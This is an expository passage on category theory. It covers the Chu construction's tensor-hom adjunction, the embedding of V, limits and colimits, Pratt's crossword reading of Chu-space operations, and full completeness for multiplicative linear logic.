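Hom(𝒜 ⊗ ℬ, 𝒞) ≅ Hom(𝒜, ℬ ⊸ 𝒞),

which nLab's *Chu construction* leaves as an exercise. It holds because a morphism of either kind amounts to three functions

f: A × B → C, p: A × Z → Y, q: B × Z → X

such that, for all a in A, b in B and z in Z,

r(a, q(b, z)) = s(b, p(a, z)) = t(f(a, b), z).

Let (f, k) be a morphism from 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ to 𝒞. Its forward part f is a function from A × B to C. Its backward part k sends each z to a state of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ, which is a pair (φ, ψ) depending on z. Let p(a, z) = φ(a) and q(b, z) = ψ(b). Since (φ, ψ) is a state, r(a, q(b, z)) = s(b, p(a, z)), and this value is the entry of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ at (a, b) and k(z). By the adjointness condition for (f, k), the same entry equals t(f(a, b), z), so the three evaluations agree. Conversely, reversing these steps shows that any three functions f, p and q whose evaluations agree give a morphism.

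Take a morphism from 𝒜 to ℬ ⊸ 𝒞. The states of ℬ ⊸ 𝒞 are the pairs (b, z), so the backward part is a function q from B × Z to X. The forward part sends each a to a morphism (g, h) from ℬ to 𝒞. Define f(a, b) = g(b) and p(a, z) = h(z). Since (g, h) is a morphism, s(b, p(a, z)) = t(f(a, b), z), and this value is the entry of ℬ ⊸ 𝒞 at (g, h) and (b, z). The adjointness condition for the morphism from 𝒜 to ℬ ⊸ 𝒞 equates that entry with r(a, q(b, z)). These are the same three functions and the same equations as before, and the steps are again reversible.

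The bijection is also natural. Composing with a morphism (g, h) from 𝒞 to another space 𝒞′ replaces f(a, b) by g(f(a, b)) and the argument z of p and q by h(z′), for both kinds of morphism. Changing 𝒜 or ℬ also affects both kinds in the same way. A morphism (g, h) from 𝒜 to 𝒜′ induces a morphism from 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ to 𝒜′ ⊗ ℬ, which sends (a, b) to (g(a), b) and sends a state (φ, ψ) of 𝒜′ ⊗ ℬ back to (φ ∘ g, h ∘ ψ).

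The tensor is commutative because exchanging 𝒜 and ℬ in the description by three functions only exchanges p and q. The unit ℐ has one point ∗ and K as its set of states, and its entry at each state k is k. The points of ℐ ⊗ 𝒜 are the pairs (∗, a), which correspond to the points of 𝒜. A state of ℐ ⊗ 𝒜 consists of a function from {∗} to X, which picks out one state x of 𝒜, and a function ψ from A to K with ψ(a) = r(a, x). Since x determines ψ, the states correspond to the elements of X. The entry at a and x is r(a, x), so ℐ ⊗ 𝒜 is isomorphic to 𝒜.

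To prove associativity, we add a fourth space 𝒟 = (D, u, T) and describe the morphisms from (𝒜 ⊗ ℬ) ⊗ 𝒞 to 𝒟. By the result just proved, with 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ in place of 𝒜, such a morphism consists of functions

(A × B) × C → D, (A × B) × T → Z, C × T → [𝒜, ℬ*].

The last function sends each (c, τ) to a state of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ, so it amounts to two functions, A × C × T → Y and B × C × T → X, whose evaluations agree. This makes four functions in total, each of which takes an element from three of the sets A, B, C and T and returns something to evaluate against an element of the fourth. The morphism condition equates the four resulting elements of K for every choice of a, b, c and τ.

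This description treats 𝒜, ℬ and 𝒞 alike, so it also applies to the morphisms from 𝒜 ⊗ (ℬ ⊗ 𝒞) to 𝒟. The morphisms from the two triple products to any 𝒟 therefore correspond naturally. Taking each triple product in turn as 𝒟, we get morphisms in both directions that correspond to identities, and these are inverse to each other. The definition of a closed category also requires these isomorphisms to satisfy coherence conditions. For example, the two ways of moving the brackets from ((𝒜 ⊗ ℬ) ⊗ 𝒞) ⊗ 𝒟 to 𝒜 ⊗ (ℬ ⊗ (𝒞 ⊗ 𝒟)) must give the same isomorphism. They do, because a morphism out of a fourfold tensor amounts to five functions, and moving the brackets leaves all five unchanged.

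The last step is to show that ⊥, the single column in which each element of K appears once, is a dualizing object. A morphism from 𝒜 to ⊥ amounts to a choice of a state of 𝒜, so the points of 𝒜 ⊸ ⊥ correspond to the states of 𝒜. The states of 𝒜 ⊸ ⊥ are the elements of A × {∗}, which correspond to the points of 𝒜, and the entry at x and a is r(a, x). So 𝒜 ⊸ ⊥ is the transpose 𝒜*.

Transposing twice returns the original matrix, but ⊥ is dualizing only if one particular arrow from 𝒜 to 𝒜** is an isomorphism. We get this arrow from the evaluation 𝒜* ⊗ 𝒜 → ⊥, which corresponds to the identity on 𝒜*. If we omit the one-element factor {∗}, the evaluation's three functions are the map (x, a) ↦ r(a, x), the identity on X and the identity on A. Swapping 𝒜* and 𝒜 exchanges the two identities. The resulting morphism from 𝒜 to 𝒜** is the identity on points and on states, so it is an isomorphism and ⊥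 is dualizing.

### What changes for other closed categories

Each of the expressions r(a, q(b, z)), s(b, p(a, z)) and t(f(a, b), z) contains a, b and z exactly once. The condition therefore makes sense in any closed category V, even if V, unlike Set, has no general way to copy or discard elements. The condition is that three arrows from A ⊗ B ⊗ Z to d are equal. For vector spaces, these arrows are three ways to compute a scalar that is linear in each of a, b and z.

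Shulman (2020) proves the general case along these lines in *The 2-Chu-Dialectica Construction and the Polycategory of Multivariable Adjunctions*. On states, a morphism from 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ to 𝒞 is an arrow Z → [𝒜, ℬ*]. By the universal property of the pullback, this is the same as two arrows Z → A ⊸ Y and Z → B ⊸ X that agree in (A ⊗ B) ⊸ d. Currying turns them into arrows A ⊗ Z → Y and B ⊗ Z → X, which take the place of p and q. The same argument applies to the arrow A → [ℬ, 𝒞] for morphisms from 𝒜 to ℬ ⊸ 𝒞. Both steps concern arrows into a pullback, so the proof does not require the tensor product of V to preserve pullbacks.

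For sets, the internal hom [𝒜, ℬ] is the set of morphisms from 𝒜 to ℬ. In general it is an object of V, and the morphisms from 𝒜 to ℬ correspond to the arrows from I to [𝒜, ℬ]. For pairs of vector spaces, I is the field k, and a linear map from k to [𝒜, ℬ] picks out one vector of [𝒜, ℬ], which is one morphism.

If V lacks some pullbacks, Chu(V, d) may have no tensor product, but maps in several variables still exist. Shulman defines a map from one list of objects to another as a family of arrows whose evaluations all agree. This extends the descriptions by three and four functions. These maps form a polycategory, a structure with arrows between lists of objects. When V is closed and has pullbacks, a single object 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ can stand for the list 𝒜, ℬ.

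Chu's original proof had a gap at this level of generality. In several places it relied on certain diagrams commuting in every closed category, for which Chu cited a forthcoming theorem by Szabo. According to Barr's *∗-Autonomous categories and linear logic* (1999), Szabo's paper never appeared, and others later questioned Szabo's claims. Barr gives two repairs. One is to assume that two different arrows out of an object always differ on some arrow from I into it, just as two different functions differ on some element. The other is to use a general theorem published by Jay in 1989. Either way, one can check the diagrams by calculating with elements. Shulman's approach also avoids the problem, because isomorphisms that come from a universal property fit together automatically.

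### The simplest case

Suppose that d is a terminal object 1, which means that every object has exactly one arrow to it. In Set, any one-element set is terminal. There is then only one possible pairing for each A and X, and the adjointness condition always holds. So Chu(V, 1) is just the easy self-dual category of pairs of objects that exists for every V. When V is closed and has finite products, it turns out to be star-autonomous as well. The pullbacks become products:

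(A, X) ⊸ (B, Y) = ((A ⊸ B) × (Y ⊸ X), A ⊗ Y),

(A, X) ⊗ (B, Y) = (A ⊗ B, (A ⊸ Y) × (B ⊸ X)).

We can check the main bijection by counting morphisms in a small example. Let 𝒜, ℬ and 𝒞 each have two points and two states, over an alphabet of one letter. Then 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ has 4 points and 2² × 2² = 16 states, so there are 2⁴ × 16² = 4,096 morphisms from 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ to 𝒞. The internal hom ℬ ⊸ 𝒞 has 16 points and 4 states, so there are also 16² × 2⁴ = 4,096 morphisms from 𝒜 to ℬ ⊸ 𝒞.

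A more obvious tensor for these pairs would be (A ⊗ B, X ⊗ Y), but Barr points out that the category is generally not closed under this tensor. In a closed category, the tensor must distribute over coproducts. For pairs of sets, the coproduct of (B, Y) and (C, Z) is (B + C, Y × Z), where + is disjoint union. With the obvious tensor, tensoring (A, X) with this coproduct gives the states X × Y × Z, but tensoring first and then taking the coproduct gives X × Y × X × Z. With the correct formula, both orders give Yᴬ × Zᴬ × Xᴮ × Xᶜ, where Yᴬ is the set of functions from A to Y.

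Barr thinks that the construction should have been discovered from this case, without Mackey's pairs. From here one reaches a general d by a device from algebra. A ring acts on its modules, and in the same way a monoid M in a closed category, which is an object with an associative multiplication and a unit, can act on an object 𝒜 by an arrow M ⊗ 𝒜 → 𝒜. In Chu(V, 1) the pair (I, d) is such a monoid, whatever d is. By the formula above,

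(I, d) ⊗ (A, X) = (A, X × (A ⊸ d)).

An action of (I, d) on (A, X) consists of an arrow A → A and an arrow X → X × (A ⊸ d). The unit law makes A → A and the component X → X identities. This leaves an arrow X → A ⊸ d, or equivalently a pairing A ⊗ X → d, so the objects with an action of (I, d) are exactly the objects of Chu(V, d). The tensor product of two such objects 𝒜 and ℬ corresponds to the tensor product of two modules over a ring, and its states are the pullback [𝒜, ℬ*].

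### How V sits inside Chu(V, d)

The category V embeds in Chu(V, d) by a functor i that sends an object c to

i(c) = (c, evaluation, c ⊸ d).

For sets, i(c) is the matrix with a row for each element of c and every possible column, each exactly once. Consider a morphism (g, h) from i(c) to any object ℬ = (B, s, Y) of Chu(V, d). The forward part can be any arrow g: c → B. The backward part is an arrow h: Y → c ⊸ d, and the adjointness condition leaves only one choice, the curried form of the composite c ⊗ Y → B ⊗ Y → d. So

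Hom(i(c), ℬ) ≅ Hom(c, B).

If ℬ is i(b) for some b in V, its points are b, and the morphisms from i(c) to i(b) correspond exactly to the arrows from c to b in V. Different objects of V also have different images, because c is the first member of i(c). Therefore i is a full embedding. For example, a function g between two sets gives exactly one morphism between their images, whose backward part sends each φ to φ ∘ g.

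Let p be the functor that sends each object ℬ of Chu(V, d) to its points B. The last bijection then becomes Hom(i(c), ℬ) ≅ Hom(c, p(ℬ)). This natural bijection makes p the right adjoint of i. In the same sense, the internal hom of a closed category is right adjoint to its tensor product.

The embedding preserves the tensor product. The points of i(b) ⊗ i(c) are b ⊗ c, and its states are the pullback of b ⊸ (c ⊸ d) and c ⊸ (b ⊸ d) over (b ⊗ c) ⊸ d. Both maps into (b ⊗ c) ⊸ d are isomorphisms by currying, so the pullback is (b ⊗ c) ⊸ d, and i(b) ⊗ i(c) is i(b ⊗ c). For sets, a state is a function from b to Kᶜ and a function from c to Kᵇ that both correspond to the same function from b × c to K. The embedding also sends the unit of V to the unit (I, d), since I ⊸ d is d.

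The functor i does not preserve the internal hom in general. Both i(b) ⊸ i(c) and i(b ⊸ c) have b ⊸ c as their points, but the states of the first are b ⊗ (c ⊸ d) and the states of the second are (b ⊸ c) ⊸ d. If b, c and K are sets with two elements each, the first has 2 × 2² = 8 states and the second has 2⁴ = 16. The functor also doesn't usually send d to the dualizing object. As nLab notes, this happens only if the standard arrow I → d ⊸ d is an isomorphism. The arrow is an isomorphism for vector spaces with d = k, because every linear map from k to k is multiplication by a scalar. It is not one for a set K with two or more elements, because there is more than one function from K to K.

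Combining i with the dual gives a second embedding, which sends c to (c ⊸ d, c) and reverses arrows. So Chu(V, d) contains both V and Vᵒᵖ, and taking duals exchanges them. Up to isomorphism, an object lies in both images exactly when it is i(c) for some c whose standard arrow c → (c ⊸ d) ⊸ d is an isomorphism. For vector spaces with d = k, these c are the finite-dimensional spaces, which already had a duality. If c is the space of sequences with finitely many nonzero terms, i(c) pairs c with the space of all sequences. Its dual is not the image of any vector space under i, because the space of all sequences has functionals that do not come from c.

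### Limits and colimits

A diagram in a category is a collection of objects with some arrows between them. Its limit is an object with a compatible family of arrows to the members of the diagram, through which every other compatible family factors in exactly one way. Products and pullbacks are limits, as is the equalizer of two functions from S to T, which is the set of elements of S on which they agree. Reversing all the arrows gives colimits. These include coproducts and the coequalizer of two functions from S to T, which merges the two functions' values in T for each element of S. A category is complete if every diagram whose objects and arrows form a set has a limit, and cocomplete if every such diagram has a colimit.

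If V is complete and cocomplete, then so is Chu(V, d). Morphisms run forward on points and backward on states, so a colimit in Chu(V, d) combines a colimit of points with a limit of states:

colim (Aᵢ, rᵢ, Xᵢ) = (colim Aᵢ, r, lim Xᵢ),

lim (Aᵢ, rᵢ, Xᵢ) = (lim Aᵢ, r, colim Xᵢ).

Barr notes that V needs both limits and colimits, since each formula uses both. The second formula follows from the first by taking duals, so we only need to prove the first.

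For sets, a state of the colimit is a family that contains one state xᵢ from each Xᵢ, compatible with the arrows of the diagram. A point comes from some a in some Aᵢ, and the entry at this point and the family is rᵢ(a, xᵢ). We must check that merging points does not make this ambiguous. Suppose that the diagram has a morphism (g, h) from the space with index i to the space with index j. The colimit merges a with g(a), and compatibility means that xᵢ = h(xⱼ). By the adjointness condition,

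rⱼ(g(a), xⱼ) = rᵢ(a, h(xⱼ)) = rᵢ(a, xᵢ),

so both give the same entry. Now take a compatible family of morphisms from the spaces of the diagram to some 𝒞. Their forward parts combine into exactly one function out of colim Aᵢ, and their backward parts into exactly one function into lim Xᵢ. The adjointness condition for the combined pair holds because it holds for each member of the family.

In a general V, let L be lim Xᵢ. Tensoring with L preserves colimits because it has a right adjoint, so (colim Aᵢ) ⊗ L is the colimit of the objects Aᵢ ⊗ L. The composites Aᵢ ⊗ L → Aᵢ ⊗ Xᵢ → d are compatible and therefore define a single arrow r from (colim Aᵢ) ⊗ L to d.

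For coproducts of Chu spaces, the formula gives the disjoint union of the points and the product of the states. Manzouri (2017), in *The Double Category of Paired Dialgebras on the Chu Category*, proves the general formula but then writes all colimits of Chu spaces this way, which is correct only for coproducts. A counterexample is the coequalizer of the identity and the swap on M, the 2 × 2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The coequalizer merges the two points into one. It has no states, because each would have to be a state of M that the swap leaves fixed, and the swap fixes neither.

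The formulas also distinguish the product from the tensor product, although the two coincide in Set. The product of i(b) and i(c) has b × c as its points and the disjoint union of Kᵇ and Kᶜ as its states. Their tensor product has the same points, but its states are all functions from b × c to K. When b, c and K have two elements each, the product has 8 states and the tensor product has 16.

Since i has a right adjoint, it preserves all colimits that exist in V, but this example shows that it need not preserve products. It preserves the tensor but not the internal hom. Shulman (2020), in *∗-Autonomous Envelopes and Conservativity*, applies the Chu construction to a larger closed category built from V and obtains a different full embedding of V in a star-autonomous category, one that preserves both. This embedding can also preserve any chosen set of limits and colimits of nonempty diagrams.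 The diagrams must be nonempty because some closed categories have an initial object, the colimit of the empty diagram, that no full embedding in a star-autonomous category can preserve together with the tensor and the internal hom.

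## What do the operations do to a matrix?

For Chu spaces over a set K, each operation of the general theory constructs a matrix. The dual is the simplest operation because it only transposes the matrix. The other operations take two spaces, 𝒜 = (A, r, X) and ℬ = (B, s, Y).

### Sum and product

The sum 𝒜 ⊕ ℬ is the coproduct, with a row for each point of either space and a column for each pair (x, y) of states. In that column, points of 𝒜 have their entries from column x, and points of ℬ have theirs from column y. For two copies of M, the 2 × 2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, the sum is:

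| M ⊕ M | (x₁, x₁) | (x₁, x₂) | (x₂, x₁) | (x₂, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, first copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂, first copy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁, second copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂, second copy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The product 𝒜 & ℬ, which equals (𝒜* ⊕ ℬ*)*, has a row for each pair (a, b) and a column for each state of either space. Since M is its own dual, M & M is the transpose of the table above. In this case, reordering the transpose's rows and columns gives M ⊕ M again, but sums and products usually differ. For two copies of the row (1 0), the sum has the two rows 1 1 0 0 and 1 0 1 0, while the product has the single row 1 0 1 0.

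The symbols ⊕ and & come from linear logic; category theorists write + and × instead. Barr complained that the two traditions had produced "essentially inconsistent notations", and kept + and ×.

The unit of the sum is 0, a matrix with one column and no rows. The unit of the product is its transpose ⊤, which has one row and no columns. Neither has any entries, so the adjointness condition holds automatically for morphisms to or from them. Every Chu space has exactly one morphism from 0 and exactly one to ⊤.

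### The tensor product as a crossword

In *Altavista and Chu spaces*, Pratt (1998) explains the tensor product in terms of crosswords. A Chu space is treated as a dictionary whose words are its columns, with one letter for each point. The crossword grid for 𝒜 and ℬ has a row for each point of 𝒜 and a column for each point of ℬ. A solution fills the grid so that every column, read down, is a word of 𝒜 and every row, read across, is a word of ℬ. The points of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ are the squares of the grid, its states are the solutions, and the entry at a square and a solution is the letter that the solution puts in that square.

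This agrees with the definition of a state of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ as a pair of functions φ: A → Y and ψ: B → X with r(a, ψ(b)) = s(b, φ(a)). φ assigns a word of ℬ to each row of the grid, and ψ assigns a word of 𝒜 to each column. The equation requires the two words to have the same letter where they cross. If a dictionary contains the same word twice, choosing a different copy gives a different state.

The words of M are 10 and 01. For M ⊗ M there are four ways to choose words for the two rows and four ways to choose words for the two columns, which gives 16 candidate pairs. Only two of them fit together. One solution has the rows 10 and 01, and the other has the rows 01 and 10. So M ⊗ M is a 4 × 2 matrix:

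| M ⊗ M | rows 10, 01 | rows 01, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (a₁, a₁) | 1 | 0 |
| (a₁, a₂) | 0 | 1 |
| (a₂, a₁) | 0 | 1 |
| (a₂, a₂) | 1 | 0 |

M has no repeated rows, but M ⊗ M does, and merging them gives M again. The tensor product of two biextensional spaces can thus have equal rows, though never equal columns. If neither dictionary repeats a word, the letters in a filled grid determine which words it uses, so different states have different columns. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, a post in Garrabrant's series, proves that replacing either factor with a biextensionally equivalent one gives an equivalent tensor product, so collapsing the factors before multiplying does not change the collapse of the result.

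Pratt notes that deciding whether 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ has any states is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also give fast methods for a very large class of other search problems. To see why, let the points of ℬ be six people and let its columns be committees of three, with a 1 for each member. In a solution for M ⊗ ℬ, both rows are committees and every column contains exactly one 1, so the solution divides the six people into two of the listed committees. If we replace M by a q × q matrix with 1s only on the diagonal and use 3q people, a solution is a choice of q committees that together contain everyone exactly once. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

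The morphisms from 𝒜 to ℬ are the states of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ*, so deciding whether a morphism exists is just as hard as deciding whether 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ* has a state. Garrabrant suggested this as a conjecture in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, more than twenty years after Pratt's message.

### Par and the internal hom

We compute 𝒜 ⅋ ℬ = (𝒜* ⊗ ℬ*)* by transposing both matrices, solving the crossword and transposing the result. The words are now the rows of the original matrices. The grid has a square for each pair (x, y) of states. These squares are the states of 𝒜 ⅋ ℬ, and the solutions are its points. M ⅋ M is therefore the transpose of M ⊗ M. It is the 2 × 4 matrix with rows 1 0 0 1 and 0 1 1 0, which has repeated columns instead of repeated rows and also collapses to M.

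The internal hom 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ is 𝒜* ⅋ ℬ. Each morphism (g, h) from 𝒜 to ℬ fills a grid with a row for each point a of 𝒜 and a column for each state y of ℬ. The entry at (a, y) is s(g(a), y), which equals r(a, h(y)), so row a is a row of ℬ and column y is a column of 𝒜. For biextensional spaces, a morphism from 𝒜 to ℬ is therefore the same thing as a matrix whose rows all come from ℬ and whose columns all come from 𝒜. The matrix of M ⊸ M has two rows, 1 0 0 1 from the identity and 0 1 1 0 from the swap. It is the same matrix as M ⅋ M, because M is its own dual.

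The table lists the five operations with their units and the size of the result for two copies of M. The tensor's unit ℐ, written 1 in linear logic, is a single row containing each letter of K once. The unit ⊥ of par is the corresponding column.

| Operation | Points | States | Unit | Size for M and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 𝒜 ⊕ ℬ | points of 𝒜 or ℬ | pairs (x, y) | 0 | 4 × 4 |
| 𝒜 & ℬ | pairs (a, b) | states of 𝒜 or ℬ | ⊤ | 4 × 4 |
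| 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ | pairs (a, b) | morphisms 𝒜 → ℬ* | ℐ | 4 × 2 |
| 𝒜 ⅋ ℬ | morphisms 𝒜* → ℬ | pairs (x, y) | ⊥ | 2 × 4 |
| 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ | morphisms 𝒜 → ℬ | pairs (a, y) | none | 2 × 4 |

Although the internal hom has no unit in the usual sense, ℐ ⊸ 𝒜 is isomorphic to 𝒜.

For M, the tensor and par differ only by repeated rows and columns, but this is not typical. Over {0, 1}, the unit ℐ is the row (1 0), and ℐ ⊗ ℐ is ℐ. The par ℐ ⅋ ℐ has four states, one for each pair of letters. A point would be a 2 × 2 grid in which every row, read across, and every column, read down, is the word 10. The top right square would have to contain 0 because of its row and 1 because of its column, so ℐ ⅋ ℐ has no points. Its four columns therefore have no entries, so they are all equal, and it collapses to 0. ℐ has a point and is its own collapse, so the tensor and par of ℐ with itself are not even biextensionally equivalent.

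The conflict at one square illustrates a general obstacle. In a solution for 𝒜 ⅋ ℬ, the letter at (x, y) must occur in both column x of 𝒜 and column y of ℬ. If some column of 𝒜 shares no letter with some column of ℬ, then 𝒜 ⅋ ℬ has no points. For the same reason, 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ has no states if some row of 𝒜 shares no letter with some row of ℬ.

### Points, states and entries as morphisms

The morphisms from ℐ to 𝒜 correspond to the points of 𝒜, and the morphisms from 𝒜 to ⊥ correspond to its states. The morphism for a state x sends each point a to the letter r(a, x).

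The entries of the matrix are morphisms too. The forward and backward functions of a morphism from ℐ to ⊥ each choose a letter, and the adjointness condition makes the two letters equal. If we compose the morphism ℐ → 𝒜 for a point a with the morphism 𝒜 → ⊥ for a state x, the forward functions send the point of ℐ first to a and then to r(a, x). The composite is therefore the letter r(a, x). M has two morphisms from ℐ and two to ⊥, and their four composites are the four entries of the matrix.

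So if we know which objects are ℐ and ⊥, we can recover every matrix, up to the names of its points, states and letters, from the way arrows compose. The adjointness condition also turns out to be a familiar law. Let f = (g, h) be a morphism from 𝒜 to ℬ, and write a and y for the morphisms ℐ → 𝒜 and ℬ → ⊥ that correspond to a point and a state. Then f ∘ a is the point g(a), y ∘ f is the state h(y), and associativity gives

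(y ∘ f) ∘ a = y ∘ (f ∘ a).

The left side is r(a, h(y)) and the right side is s(g(a), y).

### What happens when letters merge

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* contains an example with a larger alphabet. Jack, Kate and Luke vote for or against a party, and each letter is the set of people who vote for it, which gives eight letters. Jack's matrix has a row for each way he can vote and a column for each way the other two can:

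| Jack | neither | Kate | Luke | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | J | JK | JL | JKL |
| against | ∅ | K | L | KL |

Kate's and Luke's matrices have the same form. The tensor product of Jack's and Kate's matrices has four points, one for each combination of their votes. There are 16 × 16 = 256 candidate pairs of functions. In a solution, the letter in each square must match the votes of Jack and Kate there. Each column of Jack's matrix fixes Luke's vote, so his vote is constant down each column. Kate's matrix likewise makes it constant along each row, so it is the same in all four squares, which leaves two solutions. The 4 × 2 matrix is the transpose of Luke's matrix.

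Now suppose the party takes place if at least two people vote for it, and we replace each letter by Y or N accordingly. After collapse, Jack's and Kate's matrices both have the rows Y Y N (for) and Y N N (against). Their tensor product has six states after collapse. Depending on the state, the party always takes place, never takes place, depends only on Jack's vote, depends only on Kate's vote, requires both votes, or requires at least one. If we instead take the tensor product first and replace the letters afterwards, only the last two states remain, the first for Luke voting against the party and the second for Luke voting for it.

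The order matters because the states of a tensor product are solutions of equations between letters, and merging letters can make more of these equations true. The order does not matter for sums and products, because the definitions of their points and states do not refer to the letters, and their entries are copies of entries of 𝒜 and ℬ.

### Using each premise once

A proof in linear logic must use each premise exactly once, while a proof in ordinary logic can use a premise several times or not at all. Baylor and Hilsenrath, in *An Introduction to Linearly Distributive Categories*, give the example of a dollar that buys an apple and is then gone. Linear logic allows copying and discarding only for specially marked formulas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains.

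Linear logic therefore has two kinds of "and". If apples and oranges cost a dollar each, one dollar buys "apple & orange", a choice between the two, while two dollars buy "apple ⊗ orange", which is both. The connective ⊸ is implication, and the dual is negation. Pratt points out that under this reading, the formula 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ = (𝒜 ⊗ ℬ*)* is the familiar law that "A implies B" means "not both A and not B".

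Chu spaces also behave like resources under the tensor product, in that they cannot always be copied or discarded. Copying M would mean sending each point a of M to the point (a, a) of M ⊗ M. Both (a₁, a₁) and (a₂, a₂) have the row 1 0, so the columns of M ⊗ M pull back to a column of two 1s and a column of two 0s. M has neither column, so the copying function is not part of a morphism. M also cannot be discarded, because there is no morphism from M to ℐ. For the product &, by contrast, the function that sends a to (a, a) is always part of a morphism from 𝒜 to 𝒜 & 𝒜, and there are always morphisms from 𝒜 & ℬ to 𝒜 and to ℬ.

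In linear logic, the symbol ! in front of a formula means that a proof can copy and discard it. Barr requires a model of the full logic to have an operation ! with !(𝒜 & ℬ) ≅ !𝒜 ⊗ !ℬ, and some further structure. Over sets, we can let !𝒜 have the same points as 𝒜 and every possible column once. This is the image of the set A under the embedding of Set in Chu(Set, K). Both sides of Barr's condition then have A × B as their set of points and all functions from A × B to K as their columns. Copying works because every column of the target pulls back to a column that !𝒜 has. For example, !M has two rows and four columns, and !M ⊗ !M has four rows and sixteen columns.

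### Which families of morphisms come from proofs?

Pratt (1997), in *The notion of Chu space*, calls linear logic "the natural logic of Chu spaces". A theorem of Devarajan and colleagues makes this precise for the unit-free multiplicative fragment of linear logic. Formulas in this fragment combine variables using only ⊗, ⅋ and the dual, with ⊸ as an abbreviation.

If we substitute Chu spaces for the variables of a formula, we get a Chu space. A proof that F implies G then gives a morphism from F to G for every choice of the spaces. For example, there are two proofs that P ⊗ P implies P ⊗ P, because we can match the two copies of P on the left with the two on the right in either order. One proof gives the identity, and the other gives the morphism that sends (a, b) to (b, a). Full completeness means that every suitable family of morphisms comes from a proof, whereas ordinary completeness means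 only that every valid formula has a proof.

This would be false without some restriction on the families. For instance, a family could swap the points and states of M and be the identity on every other Chu space, but no proof that P implies P produces such a family. Category theorists would normally require the family to be natural, that is, compatible with every morphism between the spaces we substitute. But P appears on both sides of the hom in P ⊸ P, so a morphism from 𝒜 to ℬ does not give a morphism between 𝒜 ⊸ 𝒜 and ℬ ⊸ ℬ. For such formulas, they use a substitute called dinaturality. In 1997 Pratt used it to prove full completeness for formulas in which each variable occurs once positively and once negatively. Pratt also found a dinatural family from P ⊸ P to P ⊸ P that no proof produces.

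Devarajan and colleagues replace morphisms with relations. A Chu relation between 𝒜 and ℬ consists of a relation between their points and a relation between their states, such that r(a, x) = s(b, y) whenever a is related to b and x is related to y. A morphism is the special case in which the first relation is a function from A to B and the second is a function from Y to X. Unlike functions, relations can always be reversed, so they extend to formulas like P ⊸ P. A family of morphisms is logical if it respects all Chu relations, meaning that whenever we relate the spaces in one substitution to those in another, the two corresponding morphisms send related points to related points and related states to related states.

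The theorem is that, over the alphabet {0, 1}, every logical family comes from exactly one cut-free proof, which is a proof without intermediate lemmas. We can check this directly when F and G are both P. The only morphism from ℐ to itself is the identity. A point a of a space 𝒜 gives a morphism from ℐ to 𝒜, and hence a Chu relation that relates the point of ℐ only to a. A logical family must therefore send a to itself. The transposed argument with ⊥ shows that it also sends each state to itself. So the only logical family from P to P is the identity, which is what the only cut-free proof gives.

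The general proof uses coherence spaces, Girard's original model of linear logic. A coherence space is a graph, and Lafont and Streicher had shown how to turn it into a Chu space. The points are the sets of vertices that are all joined to one another, and the states are the sets with no two vertices joined. The matrix entry for a point and a state is the number of vertices they share, which is always 0 or 1. A full completeness theorem already existed for coherence spaces, but it applied to a logic with an additional rule called MIX, which derives A ⅋ B from A ⊗ B. Devarajan and colleagues restrict a logical family to coherence spaces and so obtain a proof that may use MIX.

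To show that this proof also describes the family on all other Chu spaces, they represent each matrix by a graph. The graph has a vertex for each point, each state and each 1 in the matrix, and it joins each point to the 1s in its row and those 1s to one another. For M, this gives six vertices and two edges. Each row becomes a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and each column becomes a set in which no two are joined. A row's set and a column's set share a vertex exactly when the matrix has a 1 where that row and column meet. This gives a Chu relation between the matrix and the Chu space of the graph, and the logical family must respect it.

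The last step is to exclude MIX. MIX cannot hold for all Chu spaces, because ℐ ⊗ ℐ has a point and ℐ ⅋ ℐ has none, so there is no morphism from the first to the second. Since the theorem leaves out units, Devarajan and colleagues use another matrix, J, which has a 1 in its bottom right corner and 0s elsewhere. In a tensor product of several copies of J, the only point whose row contains a 1 is the one that uses the second point of J in every place. A morphism from this tensor product to J must send every other point to the first point of J, whose row is all 0s. A Chu relation with the one-entry matrix (1) forces a logical family to send the point whose row contains a 1 to the second point of J. Changing any input from the second point to the first therefore changes the result, so the family depends on every input and the proof it comes from does not need MIX. This argument covers formulas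 that are pars of tensors of variables and their duals, and an induction extends the theorem to all other formulas in the fragment.

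## Is the Chu construction a natural choice or one among many?

Barr found the structure of Chu(V, d) by guessing half of each formula and solving for the rest. Pavlović wrote that the construction "looked a bit mysterious and ad hoc" next to the other methods in the 1979 monograph. Later work made it look less accidental by describing Chu(V, d) as a category of modules and finding its universal property. But mathematicians have also had reasons to change almost every part of the definition.

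### Chu spaces as modules

In 1996 Barr gave a "rational reconstruction" of how someone might have discovered the construction. It uses the fact that the objects of Chu(V, d) are the objects of V × Vᵒᵖ, which is Chu(V, 1), with an action of the commutative monoid (I, d). The monoid's multiplication (I, d × d) → (I, d) consists of the identity on I and the diagonal arrow d → d × d, which for sets sends a letter k to (k, k).

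The morphisms also match, because the adjointness condition is the usual requirement that a map of modules preserve the action. For sets, the action on (A, X) sends each state x to the pair consisting of x and its column, the function a ↦ r(a, x). A pair of functions g: A → B and h: Y → X preserves the actions if the column of h(y) is the column of y pulled back along g, which is the adjointness condition r(a, h(y)) = s(g(a), y).

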